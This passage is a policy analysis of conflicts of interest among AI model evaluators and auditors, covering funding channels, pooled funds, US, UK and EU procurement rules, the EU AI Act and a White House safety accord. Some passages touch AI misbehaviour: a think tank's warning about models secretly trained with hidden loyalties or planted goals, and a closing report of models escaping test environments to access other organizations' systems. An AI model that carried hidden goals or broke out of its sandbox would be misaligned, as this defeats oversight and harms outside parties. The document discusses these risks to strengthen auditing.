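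For these reasons, the 29 percent figure does not estimate how often AI evaluators mislead anyone. But the experiment does show that certificates, time limits and the threat of punishment can fail when the client still chooses and pays the evaluator.

### Channels of influence

#### Fees and computing credits

The pollution and bond studies examined fees most directly. Credits for free computing or model use are a less obvious channel of influence. In *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026) studied who controlled the tests and resources in 12 African evaluation projects. They counted a charitable grant as the evaluator's own resource for as long as it lasted, but treated provider credits as only partly under the evaluator's control, because the provider can withdraw them.

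In those projects, evaluators that designed their own tests but didn't control the computing and model access never achieved more than partial independence. This is partly true by definition, because Adan and colleagues count the ability to continue without a provider's approval as part of independence. The distinction between grants and credits is still useful to a contracting officer, because an evaluator can spend a $200,000 cash grant on another company's computing, while $200,000 in credits may be usable only with the developer that gave them.

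#### Continued access and publication approval

Evaluators can replace a lost fee with a donation, but only the developer can give them access to an unreleased closed model. Adan and colleagues describe an implicit pressure to avoid findings that could jeopardize future access. This pressure is hard to observe because an evaluator might avoid an awkward question without being told to.

Client approval of publication can mislead readers even if the evaluator is completely honest. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* argues that developers largely control what outsiders assess and what the public sees. Anthropic's redactions to METR's report are an example of control over what the public sees, though they don't show that the company changed METR's conclusions. The Gujarat experiment provides little evidence about publication approval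 because auditors sent their reports to the regulator under both systems.

#### Jobs, investments and shared donors

*A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) includes later employment at a developer, shares in the company, and heavy reliance on one client among the risks to assessors' independence. Shares are a practical concern because many people with the right skills come from AI companies and may not be able to sell their stock for some time. Evaluation organizations can also have investments. Epoch AI puts part of its funds into AI and semiconductor stocks within a diversified portfolio, so it would lose money if the industry's value fell, although one report on one model would rarely have much effect.

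Donors who support several evaluators and own shares in AI companies create a more indirect tie between evaluators and developers. The closest evidence again comes from bond ratings. Kedia, Rajgopal and Zhou (2015), in *Does it matter who owns Moody's?*, studied two shareholders that together owned about 23.5 percent of Moody's from 2001 to 2010. Compared with S&P, Moody's gave more favorable ratings to companies in which those shareholders had important investments. The difference was greater when the investments were larger or had been held longer.

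A funder's other investments can matter even if the funder is not the client. But unlike a shareholder, a donor to a nonprofit usually doesn't vote on directors or share in profits, and its main power is to stop giving. Donations can vary widely from year to year. The blog post *Who Funds the Watchdogs* gives the example of Redwood Research, an AI safety nonprofit that reported about $10 million in revenue in 2023 and $22,060 in 2024. Such figures can exaggerate how much funding fluctuates, because a nonprofit may record a multi-year grant all at once. They also don't show that any donor withdrew over a finding.

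### Pooled funding and assigned evaluators

Koivula and Tlaie propose that AI companies pay into a common fund, run by an independent nonprofit, that would choose and pay the assessors. Assessors would rotate among companies. Each company might contribute 0.05 percent of its capital spending on general-purpose AI, or about $10 million to $50 million for a top company. A $10 million contribution would cover about 30 orders the size of the one NIST gave SecureBio.

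*Key Institutional Considerations* proposes a mandatory version. A separately governed administrator would collect fees from companies into a fund and pick evaluators using published rules. Companies could object to an evaluator that had a conflict or lacked the right qualifications, but they couldn't choose a replacement. The fund would also keep a reserve for repeat tests, which neither the companies nor the original evaluator could block.

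The Gujarat experiment supports combining pooled money with assigned auditors and checks on their work more than it supports pooled money alone. Duflo and colleagues point out that plants could still shop for a favorable auditor if a central pool paid auditors but didn't assign them, and they argue that assignment without checks would leave room for secret payments. An AI fund that let each developer choose its evaluator from an approved list would still allow this kind of shopping.

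The table compares the channels under a fund that both chooses and pays evaluators.

| Channel | What the fund could change | What would remain |
|---|---|---|
| Fees | Developers could not choose a lenient evaluator or withhold its pay | Other paid work for the same developer, unless the fund banned it |
| Computing credits | The fund could buy computing at normal prices | Reliance on the developer's systems to run a closed model |
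| Model access | Access could be a condition of membership or a legal duty | Late, brief or incomplete access |
| Publication approval | The fund could control the report | Redactions for security and trade secrets |
| Future jobs | The fund could require a waiting period | Hopes of a job after the period ends |
| Shared donors | Evaluators would need fewer donations | Donors' influence on work outside the fund |

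Participation would be a problem for a voluntary fund, because a developer that expected a bad report could leave. Even in Gujarat, where failing to submit an audit could lead to closure, more than a quarter of the plants in the experiment filed no report in the first year. Some of these plants had closed, and others disputed that the rule applied to them.

Paying evaluators for accuracy would also require care. *Key Institutional Considerations* would forbid paying them more for finding more failures, which could encourage them to exaggerate. Gujarat's bonus avoided this problem by rewarding readings that matched the colleges' readings, whether high or low. The same method could suit automated AI tests, but for expert judgments it might reward evaluators for guessing what the checker would think.

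A government contract already provides some of what these proposals seek, because the agency chooses and pays the evaluator, but the evaluator still has private clients. For a contracting officer, the most practical lesson from Gujarat is to pay for surprise rechecks of a random sample.

### Pressure from a government client

If a government replaces the developer as the paying client, the evaluator has a reason to please the government. *Investor-Paid Credit Ratings and Conflicts of Interest* (2018) summarizes an experiment on the equivalent problem in bond markets. Participants' ratings leaned toward the interests of their investor clients, though less so when the rated company had more sophisticated investors who could scrutinize the result. The researchers call their evidence preliminary. It suggests that no choice of payer guarantees neutrality, and that informed readers can reduce the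 bias.

AI evaluators working for the US government may now have fewer readers. An Associated Press report of 8 November 2026, published by ABC News as *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), noted that CAISSI had stopped publishing its research. According to two anonymous former officials, CAISSI officials had recently been asked to report to a White House office under an informal arrangement. The center had no permanent leader and an annual budget of $10 million, about one-eighth of its British counterpart's.

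An earlier Reuters story, *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), relayed a report by The Information that three senior CAISI officials would move to the White House to work under Michael Kratsios, the president's science and technology adviser, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had reportedly invited both men to co-manage the center six months earlier.

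Critics told the AP that officials might alter or mute findings to suit the technology industry. Others thought the move could bring the center more attention and money. Neither news report identifies a finding that the White House changed. The new arrangement shortens the chain of command between CAISI and the president. CAISI had no formal independence from the president before the move, because it was already part of the executive branch, under a commerce secretary whom the president can dismiss.

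#### Bias in the government's own favor

The Foundation for American Innovation's *Secret Loyalties in Government AI* warns about models that a developer has secretly trained to favor someone. It argues that agencies have strong reason to look for a model that favors its developer or a foreign power, but not for one that favors the current administration. Developers depend on the executive branch for contracts, chip export licenses and decisions on antitrust cases. A company might therefore adjust its model to please officials without an order.

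This argument is about incentives and is not evidence that any government model has such a bias. It also weakens over time, because a new administration would have good reason to check models for loyalty to the previous one. But a hidden bias could do a lot of damage in four years, and it may be hard to find. In one experiment the think tank describes, auditors found a planted goal only when they had the model's weights and training data.

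The proposed remedy is an evaluator that answers to Congress, either inside GAO or in a new body. Dillingham, Pimpale and Bowman make a similar argument for reviving the Office of Technology Assessment, a former congressional agency. Using GAO could complicate matters if it both hired outside evaluators and decided bid protests involving them. A congressional evaluator would also face political pressure, but from members of both parties rather than a single president.

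#### Why the conflict rules don't help

Organizational conflict-of-interest rules protect the government from a contractor's divided interests and bidders from unfair competition, but they don't protect an evaluator from pressure by the government. Suppose a CAISI official asks an evaluator to remove a finding that a model used by several agencies gives dangerous biological advice, and hints that next year's contract depends on it. The agency that is supposed to receive the evaluator's advice has then given it a strong incentive to be less than candid. Subpart 9.5 doesn't address that incentive, because it covers conflicts arising from the evaluator's other activities and relationships.

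The contracting officer who enforces the rules works for the same government as the official applying the pressure. A bid protest wouldn't normally help either, because the work would already be under contract. Federal law protects contractors' employees from employer retaliation when they report certain kinds of wrongdoing, including a substantial and specific danger to public health. That could protect a biologist's job, but it wouldn't oblige the agency to renew the evaluator's contract.

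Having developers as clients can weaken or strengthen the pressure an evaluator feels to please a government agency. An evaluator with other income can better afford to lose a government contract. But if the agency and the developer both want a favorable result, perhaps because the agency has already bought the model, the evaluator could lose both clients by refusing to give one. The contracting officer would have a reason to examine the developer's fee, but no rule would require them to examine whether the agency itself wanted a favorable result.

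An evaluator can try to protect itself in contract negotiations by asking for payment on delivery of the agreed work regardless of its conclusions, a written record of every change that officials request, and the right to publish unclassified findings after 90 days. The agency can refuse all three terms, and Subpart 9.5 gives the evaluator no grounds to challenge the refusal.

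## British, EU and international rules on evaluator conflicts

An evaluator that tests models for CAISI may do similar work for Britain's AISI and the European AI Office, which each buy under different laws. British procurement law mainly covers the people who run a purchase and the suppliers who might gain from their conflicts. EU law is closer to the American idea of impaired objectivity. Since August 2026, the EU has also had separate independence rules for experts who test models for the European Commission.

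### Britain's Procurement Act

The *Procurement Act 2023* applies to purchases that public bodies began on or after 24 February 2025, according to Procurement Portal's *Conflicts Assessment Template*. Under section 81, the buyer must take all reasonable steps to identify and keep under review any conflicts of interest among ministers and other people acting for it. The Act counts personal, professional and financial interests, and treats anyone who influences a decision in a purchase as acting in that purchase.

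Section 82 requires the buyer to take reasonable steps to keep a conflict from giving any supplier an unfair advantage or disadvantage, and the buyer can require the supplier to help. If the advantage cannot be avoided, or the supplier refuses to take a step the buyer considers necessary, the buyer must exclude the supplier. Under the previous regulations, exclusion on this ground was optional. The government's *Guidance on Conflicts of Interest* (2024) describes a way around exclusion that resembles an American waiver. In exceptional cases, a buyer can award a contract directly to an excluded supplier if there is an overriding public interest, but it must still mitigate the conflict.

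Before inviting bids or announcing a direct award, the buyer must also prepare a conflicts assessment under section 83. The assessment lists the conflicts the buyer has found and what it is doing about them. If circumstances might lead a reasonable person to believe wrongly that a conflict exists, the buyer must also record how it will show that there is none. The buyer must confirm publicly that it has prepared the assessment but doesn't have to publish it.

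These duties do not apply to grants or to contracts below the Act's value thresholds, although the guidance recommends a proportionate version for those contracts.

#### Whether the Act reaches an evaluator's clients

If AISI pays an evaluator to test a model whose developer provides a third of the evaluator's income, the evaluator might soften its findings. Sections 81 to 83 don't address that risk in this case, because the evaluator is the supplier, no official or adviser involved in the purchase has an interest in the developer, and the developer's payments give the evaluator no unfair advantage over other bidders.

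An evaluator's clients matter under the Act if the evaluator influences a purchase. Under the guidance, buyers should check everyone involved for conflicts, including external experts, consultants and staff on loan from private companies. For example, if a British department used an evaluator's results to choose between two developers' models, the evaluator would be influencing the choice, and a contract with either developer would be a financial interest. An evaluator that helped AISI plan a testing contract and then wanted to bid for it would also be influencing a purchase in which it had a financial interest. The law firm Trowers & Hamlins counts advisers with commercial links to potential suppliers among the most significant risks in practice.

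The guidance also says buyers must manage conflicts until the contract ends. An evaluator's critics could argue that its reports influence how AISI manages the contract, and that the Act therefore covers the evaluator's clients. That argument seems weak, because the reports are the product AISI is buying, not advice about the purchase. So for ordinary model testing, AISI has to deal with biased findings through the contract or by asking bidders about their clients.

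#### AISI's published notices

DSIT's notice for its £5 million contract with Rethink Priorities UK does not mention conflicts of interest or developer clients. The award criteria were quality (70 percent), price (20 percent) and social value (10 percent). DSIT placed the contract through an existing government purchasing system for AI and used an older type of notice, so the previous procurement regulations probably applied. British government contracts commonly require suppliers to report conflicts, and this one may too, but the notice doesn't include the contract's terms.

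DSIT's *International Resource* (2025) is a transparency notice, which announces a direct award, for a purchase under the new Act. AISI runs the secretariat of the International AI Safety Report, a scientific review of AI risks, and needed an organization to hire and pay the report's contributors. Because DSIT was publishing a transparency notice, it had to prepare a conflicts assessment. The assessment had to cover people who influenced the choice of organization, but not a contributor whom the organization later hired and who also consulted for a developer.

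### EU procurement and the AI Office's tender

The term "professional conflicting interests" in the EU's Financial Regulation, which governs spending by EU institutions, fits evaluators much better. A bidder has such interests if its past or current professional activities affect, or risk affecting, its ability to perform a contract independently, impartially and objectively, according to the European Union Agency for Railways' *Professional conflicting interests*. Testing models for a developer is a professional activity, so the definition can cover work for private clients, and it doesn't require proof of bias. An EU institution that finds such interests may conclude that the bidder lacks the professional capacity to do the work properly.

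The AI Office's tender for technical help with AI safety is an obvious case for this test. The Future of Life Institute linked the tender to the Commission's powers to monitor and evaluate models under the AI Act. In February 2026, *FAR.AI Selected to Lead EU AI Act CBRN Risk Consortium* announced the award of the first lot. FAR.AI's partners are SecureBio and SaferAI, and its subcontractors are GovAI, Nemesys Insights and EquiStamp. FAR.AI is also a subcontractor on the harmful manipulation lot. That month, Technopolis Group's *AI safety project work* (2026) announced the firm's role in the work on sociotechnical risks.

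The winners' announcements don't describe the tender's conflict terms. Another 2025 tender from the same European Commission department, *Call for tenders EC-CNECT/2025/OP/0095*, is for two chatbots that explain EU law. It includes a form on which bidders declare that they have no professional conflicting interests, so the department probably wanted the same declaration from bidders who would assess frontier models.

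FAR.AI's consortium would have ties to developers to disclose in such a declaration. FAR.AI charges some developers for its work. SecureBio tested GPT-5.5 for OpenAI two months after announcing the EU contract, so the Commission would need updates as well as the original declaration. SecureBio will also fit its existing tests, including its Virology Capabilities Test, into the Commission's assessment framework. If a developer had already licensed that test, the Commission would need to know before relying on the developer's score on it.

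### Experts who evaluate models for the Commission

CAISI and AISI rely on developers for access to unreleased models. The Commission, however, can demand access to a general-purpose model under Article 92 of the AI Act and appoint independent experts to evaluate it. According to WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026), the AI Office's enforcement powers took effect on 2 August 2026. The Commission can fine developers, so an evaluation could have much more serious consequences than a voluntary test.

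The detailed rules are final. They are in the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), which the Commission adopted on 20 July. They entered into force on 10 August, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* (2026). When the Commission assesses whether an expert is independent, it must consider:

- shared ownership, governance, management, staff or resources
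- earlier appointments to evaluate models for the Commission
- contracts with the developer under evaluation, or any other provider, over at least the previous 12 months

None of these automatically disqualifies an expert. The Commission must weigh them and decide whether, for example, a testing contract that ended six months ago still affects the expert's independence. The expert must remain independent throughout the appointment. Contracts with any provider count, so the Commission would also consider an evaluator's work for a rival of the developer under test. AEF-1's bar on control does not cover such work.

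The Commission can choose experts through an open call, from a standing list or through procurement. An evaluator chosen through procurement would presumably have to satisfy both the Financial Regulation and the new independence rules. The Commission can also directly appoint members of its scientific panel, a group of up to 60 experts who advise the AI Office. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025) sets a firmer rule for panel members. During their two-year terms, they may not work for a provider or have a contract with one that could affect their independence.

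#### Declarations and objections

Each appointed expert must declare any interest that might compromise their independence or reasonably appear to. The declaration must include relevant circumstances of close family members, so it would cover the sister's job in Bak-Coleman's invented example. The Commission publishes panel members' declarations, but the 2026 rules don't require it to publish those of other experts.

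A developer can object to the expert appointed to evaluate its model. GAO hears protests only from actual or prospective bidders, so a developer whose model CAISI was testing normally couldn't object there. But the right to object does little to prevent bias in the developer's favor. A developer has no reason to complain about an evaluator it has paid well, and is more likely to object to one that has worked for its competitor. The Commission therefore needs the declaration to find ties that might make an expert too lenient.

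The Commission may end an appointment if a change in circumstances raises serious doubts about the expert's independence, or if a developer's objection "manifestly and unequivocally" proves that the expert doesn't meet the criteria. It can also order a developer to switch off logging that would record the evaluation. This helps keep private test questions from the developer, which a US agency has to do through a voluntary agreement.

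#### What the final rules left out

Uuk (2026) criticized the March draft in *Feedback on the Draft Implementing Regulation on Evaluations and Enforcement Proceedings*, written for the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risks. The draft did not require experts to declare their interests, and its list of factors did not mention research funding, access to computing or seats on advisory boards. The final declaration is broad enough to include all three if experts recognize and report them.

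Uuk compared the draft with the rules of two older EU agencies. The European Medicines Agency restricts experts who have worked for the pharmaceutical industry in the past three years, and the European Food Safety Authority asks about interests over the past five years. Both publish experts' declarations of interests. Uuk also proposed barring experts from joining or forming other ties with a model provider for 12 months after an appointment, but the final rules don't include that ban.

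Uuk recognized that a strict rule could leave the Commission with too few experts. Until August 2028, he would have let experts come straight from developers, as long as they had no current ties to any developer. After that, a conflicting relationship with any model provider in the previous 12 months would have automatically excluded an expert. The delay is practical, but the weakest rules would have applied while the Commission is deciding how to run these evaluations.

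### Evaluators chosen by developers

The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, is a voluntary way for developers to show that they comply with the AI Act. Developers that sign it generally agree to have qualified, independent external evaluators test any model with "systemic risk," the Act's category for the most capable models. The developer chooses the evaluator and is exempt in some cases, such as when it has searched and found nobody suitable.

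How independent these evaluators must be was still under discussion in mid-2026. In the European Commission's *Call for participants* (2026), published on 12 June, the AI Office invited experts to a workshop on the independence and qualifications such evaluators should have. The workshop did not cover the rules for experts the Commission itself appoints.

An evaluator could therefore be independent enough to test a model for its developer under the Code but not to evaluate the same model for the Commission. Working for the developer could itself disqualify it from the Commission's evaluation, because the Commission must consider contracts from at least the past 12 months. If most qualified evaluators did Code testing for large developers, the Commission would have to accept some recent ties or build more of its own expertise.

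### Guidance from the international network

*Best Practice*, a guide for third-party evaluators that the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science issued in July 2026, has no terms on conflicts of interest, independence or funding. The Network's ten members include the three governments compared here, the United States, Britain and the EU. The guide covers only automated tests, not red teaming or expert judgment, where a biased evaluator would have more room to favor a client.

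The guide comes closest to the subject when it advises evaluators to consider business objectives, especially when testing for private firms. In its harmless example, a company using AI in hiring might care more about finding every good candidate or about filtering out weak ones, and the evaluator should choose a measure accordingly. The guide doesn't explain what to do if a client's objective is a reassuring safety report.

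Some of the technical advice would still make bias easier to detect. An evaluator can make a model look less dangerous by making little effort to get its best performance. The Network recommends recording every setting tried and discarded, keeping full logs, and noting whether the model's safeguards were on. It also suggests reserving about 20 to 30 percent of the questions for the final test, so the evaluator cannot adjust its methods to them. A government that required these records in its contracts could check whether an evaluator had tried as hard with a client's model as with others.

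### One evaluator, three governments and two developers

Suppose that on 1 October 2026 CAISSI and AISI each hire the same evaluator to test Developer A's new model, and the Commission appoints it to evaluate that model under Article 92. The evaluator already has a contract with A to test models before release. Developer B, A's competitor, licensed one of the evaluator's test sets until June 2025, about 15 months earlier. The table shows what each authority would probably learn under its own rules.

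| Evaluator's client | CAISSI | AISI | European Commission |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer A, current contract | Should learn of it if the contract includes the Commerce Department's disclosure clause | Only if its contract requires disclosure or it asks | Should learn of it through the declaration and the review of recent contracts |
| Developer B, expired license | Only if the evaluator considers it relevant or CAISSI asks | Only if its contract requires disclosure or it asks | Perhaps; the license falls outside the 12-month minimum, but the declaration may cover it |
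| The other two governments | Only if the evaluator considers them relevant or CAISSI asks | Only if its contract requires disclosure or it asks | Only if the evaluator sees the work as a possible threat to its independence |

Developer A knows about its own contract with the evaluator but may not know that the evaluator once worked for developer B. B might want to challenge the appointment of an evaluator that A is paying, but only A has a right to object, because the Commission is evaluating A's model.

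The three authorities could also reach different decisions about the same contract. The Commission might refuse the appointment, CAISSI might hire the evaluator with a mitigation plan, and AISI might hire it without knowing the contract existed. None of the conflict rules described here requires the authorities to tell one another about the contract or their decisions. If the Commission ended the appointment because of A's payments, CAISSI and AISI could keep using the evaluator's results without learning why it had done so.

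AISI could close most of its own gap with a contract clause requiring the evaluator to list its developer clients from the past two years. The evaluator could then give the same list to CAISSI and the Commission. The evaluator's contracts with A and B would have to allow these disclosures.

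## Auditors hired by developers under the White House Accord

Under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, developers choose the outside auditors, not a government agency. President Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed the two-page document on 29 September 2026. "Super intelligence" is the administration's term for artificial intelligence.

### What the companies have promised

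The Accord calls for four layers of control, which Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, summarizes:

- internal controls that monitor a model's abilities and behavior during training and use, including cyber, biological and chemical risks
- an internal team that checks whether the controls work and whether the company fixes the problems it finds
- an independent external auditor or evaluator that assesses whether the controls work
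- an independent committee of the board of directors that receives reports from the internal teams and the outside auditor

The Accord set no deadlines, but the companies agreed to some at a meeting with the administration's AI task force, and the White House published them on 3 December. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) reports that each company is to hire an external auditor, form its internal team and announce a timetable for its technical controls by 31 December 2026. By 31 January 2027 it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls, and it will "aim" to hold a board committee meeting to review compliance. There is no deadline for finishing an audit.

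A company that hires its own auditor normally chooses and pays it. The auditor's report goes to the board committee. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said boards would review the auditors' reports independently, according to The Hitavada's *Tech giants vow to safeguard ‘super intelligence’* (2026). The committee may be independent of the company's managers, but its members are still directors who must look after the company's interests. The December list does not include publishing the report or giving it to the government.

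The Accord uses the word "independent" without defining it. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, points out that the Accord also doesn't specify who is qualified to do the assessments or how to handle conflicts of interest. A developer could hire the consultants who designed its safeguards and still say it had kept the promise.

The deadlines make it more likely that an auditor will end up checking its own work. Each company is to hire its auditor a month before its minimum standards are due, so the auditor may be the most qualified outsider available while the company is writing them. The auditor could, for example, help write the standards in January and check the company against them in June.

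The change in wording between September and December could also matter. The Accord refers to an "auditor or evaluator," which could cover METR, while the December commitment is to "hire an external auditor." METR accepts no payment from AI companies, so a developer could not hire it in the ordinary sense. A developer that relied on a free METR assessment would arguably satisfy the Accord but might not satisfy the December commitment.

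Trump told reporters that the Accord was morally binding, and Mascellino notes that it creates no new regulatory requirements. A company that breaks its promise therefore faces mainly bad publicity. Federal law prohibits deceptive business practices, so the Federal Trade Commission could bring a case against a company that advertised an independent audit it never obtained. The Commission would have a much harder time bringing a case over an audit that took place but was too friendly to the company, because the Accord doesn't define independence.

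### Why the federal conflict rules don't cover these audits

Subpart 9.5 covers only what the government buys, so it doesn't apply to these audits, even if CAISSI relies on the reports. A rival audit firm can't file a bid protest either.

The government already relies on some assessments that companies buy. Under FedRAMP, the federal program for approving cloud services, providers have long hired private firms to assess their security. The Defense Department's cybersecurity certification program for contractors works similarly. In both, the conflict-of-interest terms come from the program's own rules. The Defense Department's program, for example, bars people from assessing a company they helped prepare for such an assessment in the past three years. The White House could have put a similar term in the Accord without changing the FAR.

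The FAR's conflict rules would apply if the auditor also wanted a federal contract. Suppose an audit firm charges OpenAI $2 million to assess its controls on biological risks and reports in April that they work. In May, CAISSI seeks bids to test how easily a user can get around those controls. If the firm bid, the contracting officer would have to consider the audit as a possible conflict, because finding a serious weakness would contradict the firm's earlier report.

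The officer could require the firm to stop auditing OpenAI only by making that a condition of the CAISSI contract. The Accord would not require OpenAI's board committee to ask whether its auditor was also working for CAISSI.

Under *Aetna*, if one part of Deloitte audited a developer, an officer placing a NIST order with Deloitte's American consulting arm should consider that audit when assessing conflicts of interest. A large firm would need to check for such overlaps before taking on the audit or the order.

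An agency could also buy an Accord-style audit itself. If the Defense Department paid a firm to examine a developer's controls before buying the developer's model, Subpart 9.5 would apply to the audit contract. If the department instead told the developer to commission an audit and submit the report, the auditor would work for the developer, and the department would have to write its own conflict-of-interest terms into the requirement.

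### What two audit executives propose

Two of the first detailed calls for stricter rules came from people whose firms sell audits. Avani Desai is chief executive of Schellman, a cybersecurity assessment firm that also provides AI assurance (independent checks on AI systems and how companies manage them). Patrick Sullivan works for a competitor, A-LIGN.

Desai wants assessors to meet minimum qualifications, describe their methods openly and have the quality of their work independently checked. They would disclose their commercial relationships before starting and document how they were managing any conflict of interest. Their reports would explain what they examined and what they left out. Desai also suggests accreditation "where appropriate," meaning that an outside body would confirm that an assessor is competent and impartial.

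An honest evaluator can still mislead readers if the developer limits the audit to controls that work. For example, a developer might commission an audit of its filter on biological questions but leave out its controls on AI agents that can use a computer. A reader who saw only the words "independent audit" might think the auditor had examined both.

Sullivan's argument in Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026) is partly about competition. A credible market protects the public and keeps careless auditors from undercutting careful ones. Suppose a proper audit of a developer's controls takes six specialists three months, and another firm offers a favorable report after two weeks of interviews. If the Accord treats the reports as equal, the cheaper firm will tend to win. Gujarat's pollution auditors faced the same price pressure.

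Both executives have a commercial interest in their proposals. Schellman already does accredited work, so an accreditation requirement would be easy for it to meet and could keep out a nonprofit with excellent biologists but no accreditation. That doesn't make the proposals wrong, and Desai's article discloses that Schellman sells the services under discussion. Desai also argues that the rules have to be practical for smaller developers, and that AI audits need both technical evaluators and people experienced in checking internal controls. The second point is fair, because each group lacks the other's expertise.

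Desai's example of progress is a joint offering by the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants and the company AIUC. It combines SOC 2, an established type of report on a company's security controls, with AIUC's quarterly technical tests of AI agents. Desai acknowledges that better methods don't guarantee a credible result.

### Independence rules for financial auditors

Public companies, like developers under the Accord, pay the outside firms that audit them. The energy company Enron paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, about $25 million for auditing in 2000 and about $27 million for other work. After Enron collapsed in 2001, the United States passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which restricted what else auditors could sell to their audit clients and created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) to register and inspect audit firms.

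The main independence rule is section 210.2-01 of Title 17 of the Code of Federal Regulations, which the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) enforces. An auditor breaks it if a reasonable investor who knew all the facts would conclude that the auditor couldn't be impartial. A federal agency, by contrast, needs hard facts showing a conflict before it can exclude a bidder. Jay Clayton, who chairs the White House task force, led the SEC from 2017 to 2020, so he knows these rules well.

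The SEC rule also has specific prohibitions, and several would transfer easily to AI:

- An auditor can't keep the client's books or design its financial systems. An AI auditor could similarly be barred from designing the safeguards it examines.
- An auditor generally can't take over the client's internal audit work. An AI auditor could be barred from staffing the internal safety team that each company has promised to form.
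- The firm and the people on the audit can't own shares in the client, and the fee can't depend on the result.
- The partner in charge must leave the audit after five years and stay away for another five.
- If a member of the audit team takes a job overseeing the client's financial reporting, the firm generally loses its independence unless about a year has passed since that person worked on the audit.

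The last of these, a cooling-off period, would deal with AI evaluators who are discussing a job with the developer. AEF-1's question about current employment does not cover them.

PCAOB rules also require an audit firm each year to describe in writing, to the audit committee of the client's board, any relationship that could reasonably be thought to affect the firm's independence, and then to discuss it with the committee. The PCAOB keeps a public register of audit firms and publishes parts of its inspection reports, so investors can look up whether a firm is registered and what inspectors criticized. Auditors under the Accord have no such register.

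The Accord shares one important feature with these rules, an independent board committee. But besides receiving reports, a public company's audit committee is directly responsible by law for appointing, paying and overseeing the auditor, so a chief executive who dislikes a finding can't simply replace the firm. The six AI companies could adopt this without waiting for legislation by having the board committee sign the audit contract and requiring the committee's approval to end the contract.

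#### Laws that already set terms for technology auditors

The EU's Digital Services Act requires the largest online platforms to pay for a yearly independent audit of their compliance. Google and Meta, which have both signed the Accord, already have to buy these audits. New York City has required annual bias audits of some automated hiring tools since 2023. An auditor there isn't independent if it helped develop, distribute or use the tool, or has a financial interest in the employer or the vendor.

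| Question | White House Accord | US financial audits | EU platform audits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who hires the auditor? | The developer | The audit committee of the company's board | The platform |
| Who gets the report? | The developer's board committee | The company, its investors and the public | The platform, regulators and, with some redactions, the public |
| Can the auditor sell the client other services? | No stated limit | Some services prohibited, others need the committee's approval | No related services for 12 months before and after the audit |
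| Can the fee depend on the result? | No stated limit | No | No |
| How long can the auditor stay? | No stated limit | The lead partner leaves after five years, but the firm can stay | The firm can audit the same platform for up to 10 years in a row |

Under these rules the client still pays the auditor, so they reduce the conflict of interest without removing it. Similar limits did not stop false reports in Gujarat. Financial auditors face closer inspection and the risk of investor lawsuits, which probably makes the rules more effective for them, but an AI auditor whose report stays with a board committee would face neither.

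### Caps on revenue from one client

*Frontier AI Auditing*, the January 2026 paper on outside checks of AI companies, discusses limits on the share of an auditor's revenue that comes from one client, with thresholds of 10 and 15 percent. Both figures appear in accounting rules. Under British ethics rules, a firm generally can't audit a listed company that regularly provides more than 10 percent of its fee income. Under the international code for accountants, a firm that gets more than 15 percent of its fees from a similar client for two years in a row must tell the client's board and have another accountant review the audit, and after five years it normally has to resign. The American rules have no fixed percentage.

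A 10 percent cap is difficult to meet in a market with six large clients. If an auditor worked for all six, charged them equally and had no other income, each would provide about 16.7 percent of its revenue, which is over both the 10 and 15 percent thresholds. The auditor would need at least seven clients paying equal fees to get below 15 percent and at least ten to meet the 10 percent cap.

More realistically, an auditor would work for one, two or three of the six and earn the rest of its revenue elsewhere. If each audit costs $2 million, the auditor's total revenue must be at least $20 million under a 10 percent cap and about $13.3 million under a 15 percent cap. The table shows how much would have to come from other sources.

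| Number of the six developers audited | Other revenue needed, 10% cap | Other revenue needed, 15% cap |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $18 million (90% of total) | $11.3 million (85%) |
| 2 | $16 million (80%) | $9.3 million (70%) |
| 3 | $14 million (70%) | $7.3 million (55%) |
| 6 | $8 million (40%) | $1.3 million (10%) |

A cap on each client's share of revenue encourages an auditor to serve all six developers, because doing so requires the least outside income. That auditor could lose any one developer without much trouble but would depend heavily on the six together. FAR.AI's policy avoids this by applying its 10 percent limit to all for-profit developers combined. Under that policy, an auditor that collected $12 million from the six would need total revenue of at least $120 million.

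A cap would barely affect a large accounting firm. A $2 million audit is only 0.04 percent of revenue for a firm that earns $5 billion, even if the local partner's career depends on the client. Enron was a very important client for Andersen's Houston office but provided well under 1 percent of Andersen's worldwide revenue, so neither threshold would have caught the most famous failure of auditor independence. A better cap would also measure the client's share of revenue at the office or team doing the audit.

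Specialists would have to replace the missing income with money from donors, smaller developers or governments. Government money could create the conflicts that Subpart 9.5 is meant to control. If an evaluator took on $5 million of federal testing to reduce its dependence on OpenAI, it would look more independent under a revenue cap, but a contracting officer would then have to decide whether its work for OpenAI impaired its advice to the government.

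The international code's approach suits a new market better than an immediate ban. A small evaluator could earn more than 15 percent of its fees from one client for a couple of years if another organization reviewed its work for that client. This would give the evaluator time to find other clients, so the cap would limit long-term dependence without preventing a new firm from accepting its first big contract.

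### Evaluators who work inside a developer

In an embedded assessment, outside evaluators work within the developer for a period, with access to its staff and internal systems. The most detailed public example is METR's assessment of Anthropic, which took about eleven weeks in 2026. OpenAI announced similar arrangements in November with several organizations, including Goodfire. These arrangements were separate from the Accord's deadlines, and METR studied how fast Anthropic's research was moving, not whether its controls worked. But an Accord auditor may need similar access.

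Mascellino mentions four cases, reported by Anthropic, in which its Claude models got into other organizations' systems after reaching the internet from test environments. An auditor that read only the company's policies might have found a sensible rule about isolating tests from the internet, but one working inside the company could try to reach an outside website from a test machine, read the network logs and ask the engineers who set up the last ten tests whether they had checked the connection. The Accord specifically covers models that hack or access systems in unintended ways, so auditors should be testing whether this isolation works.

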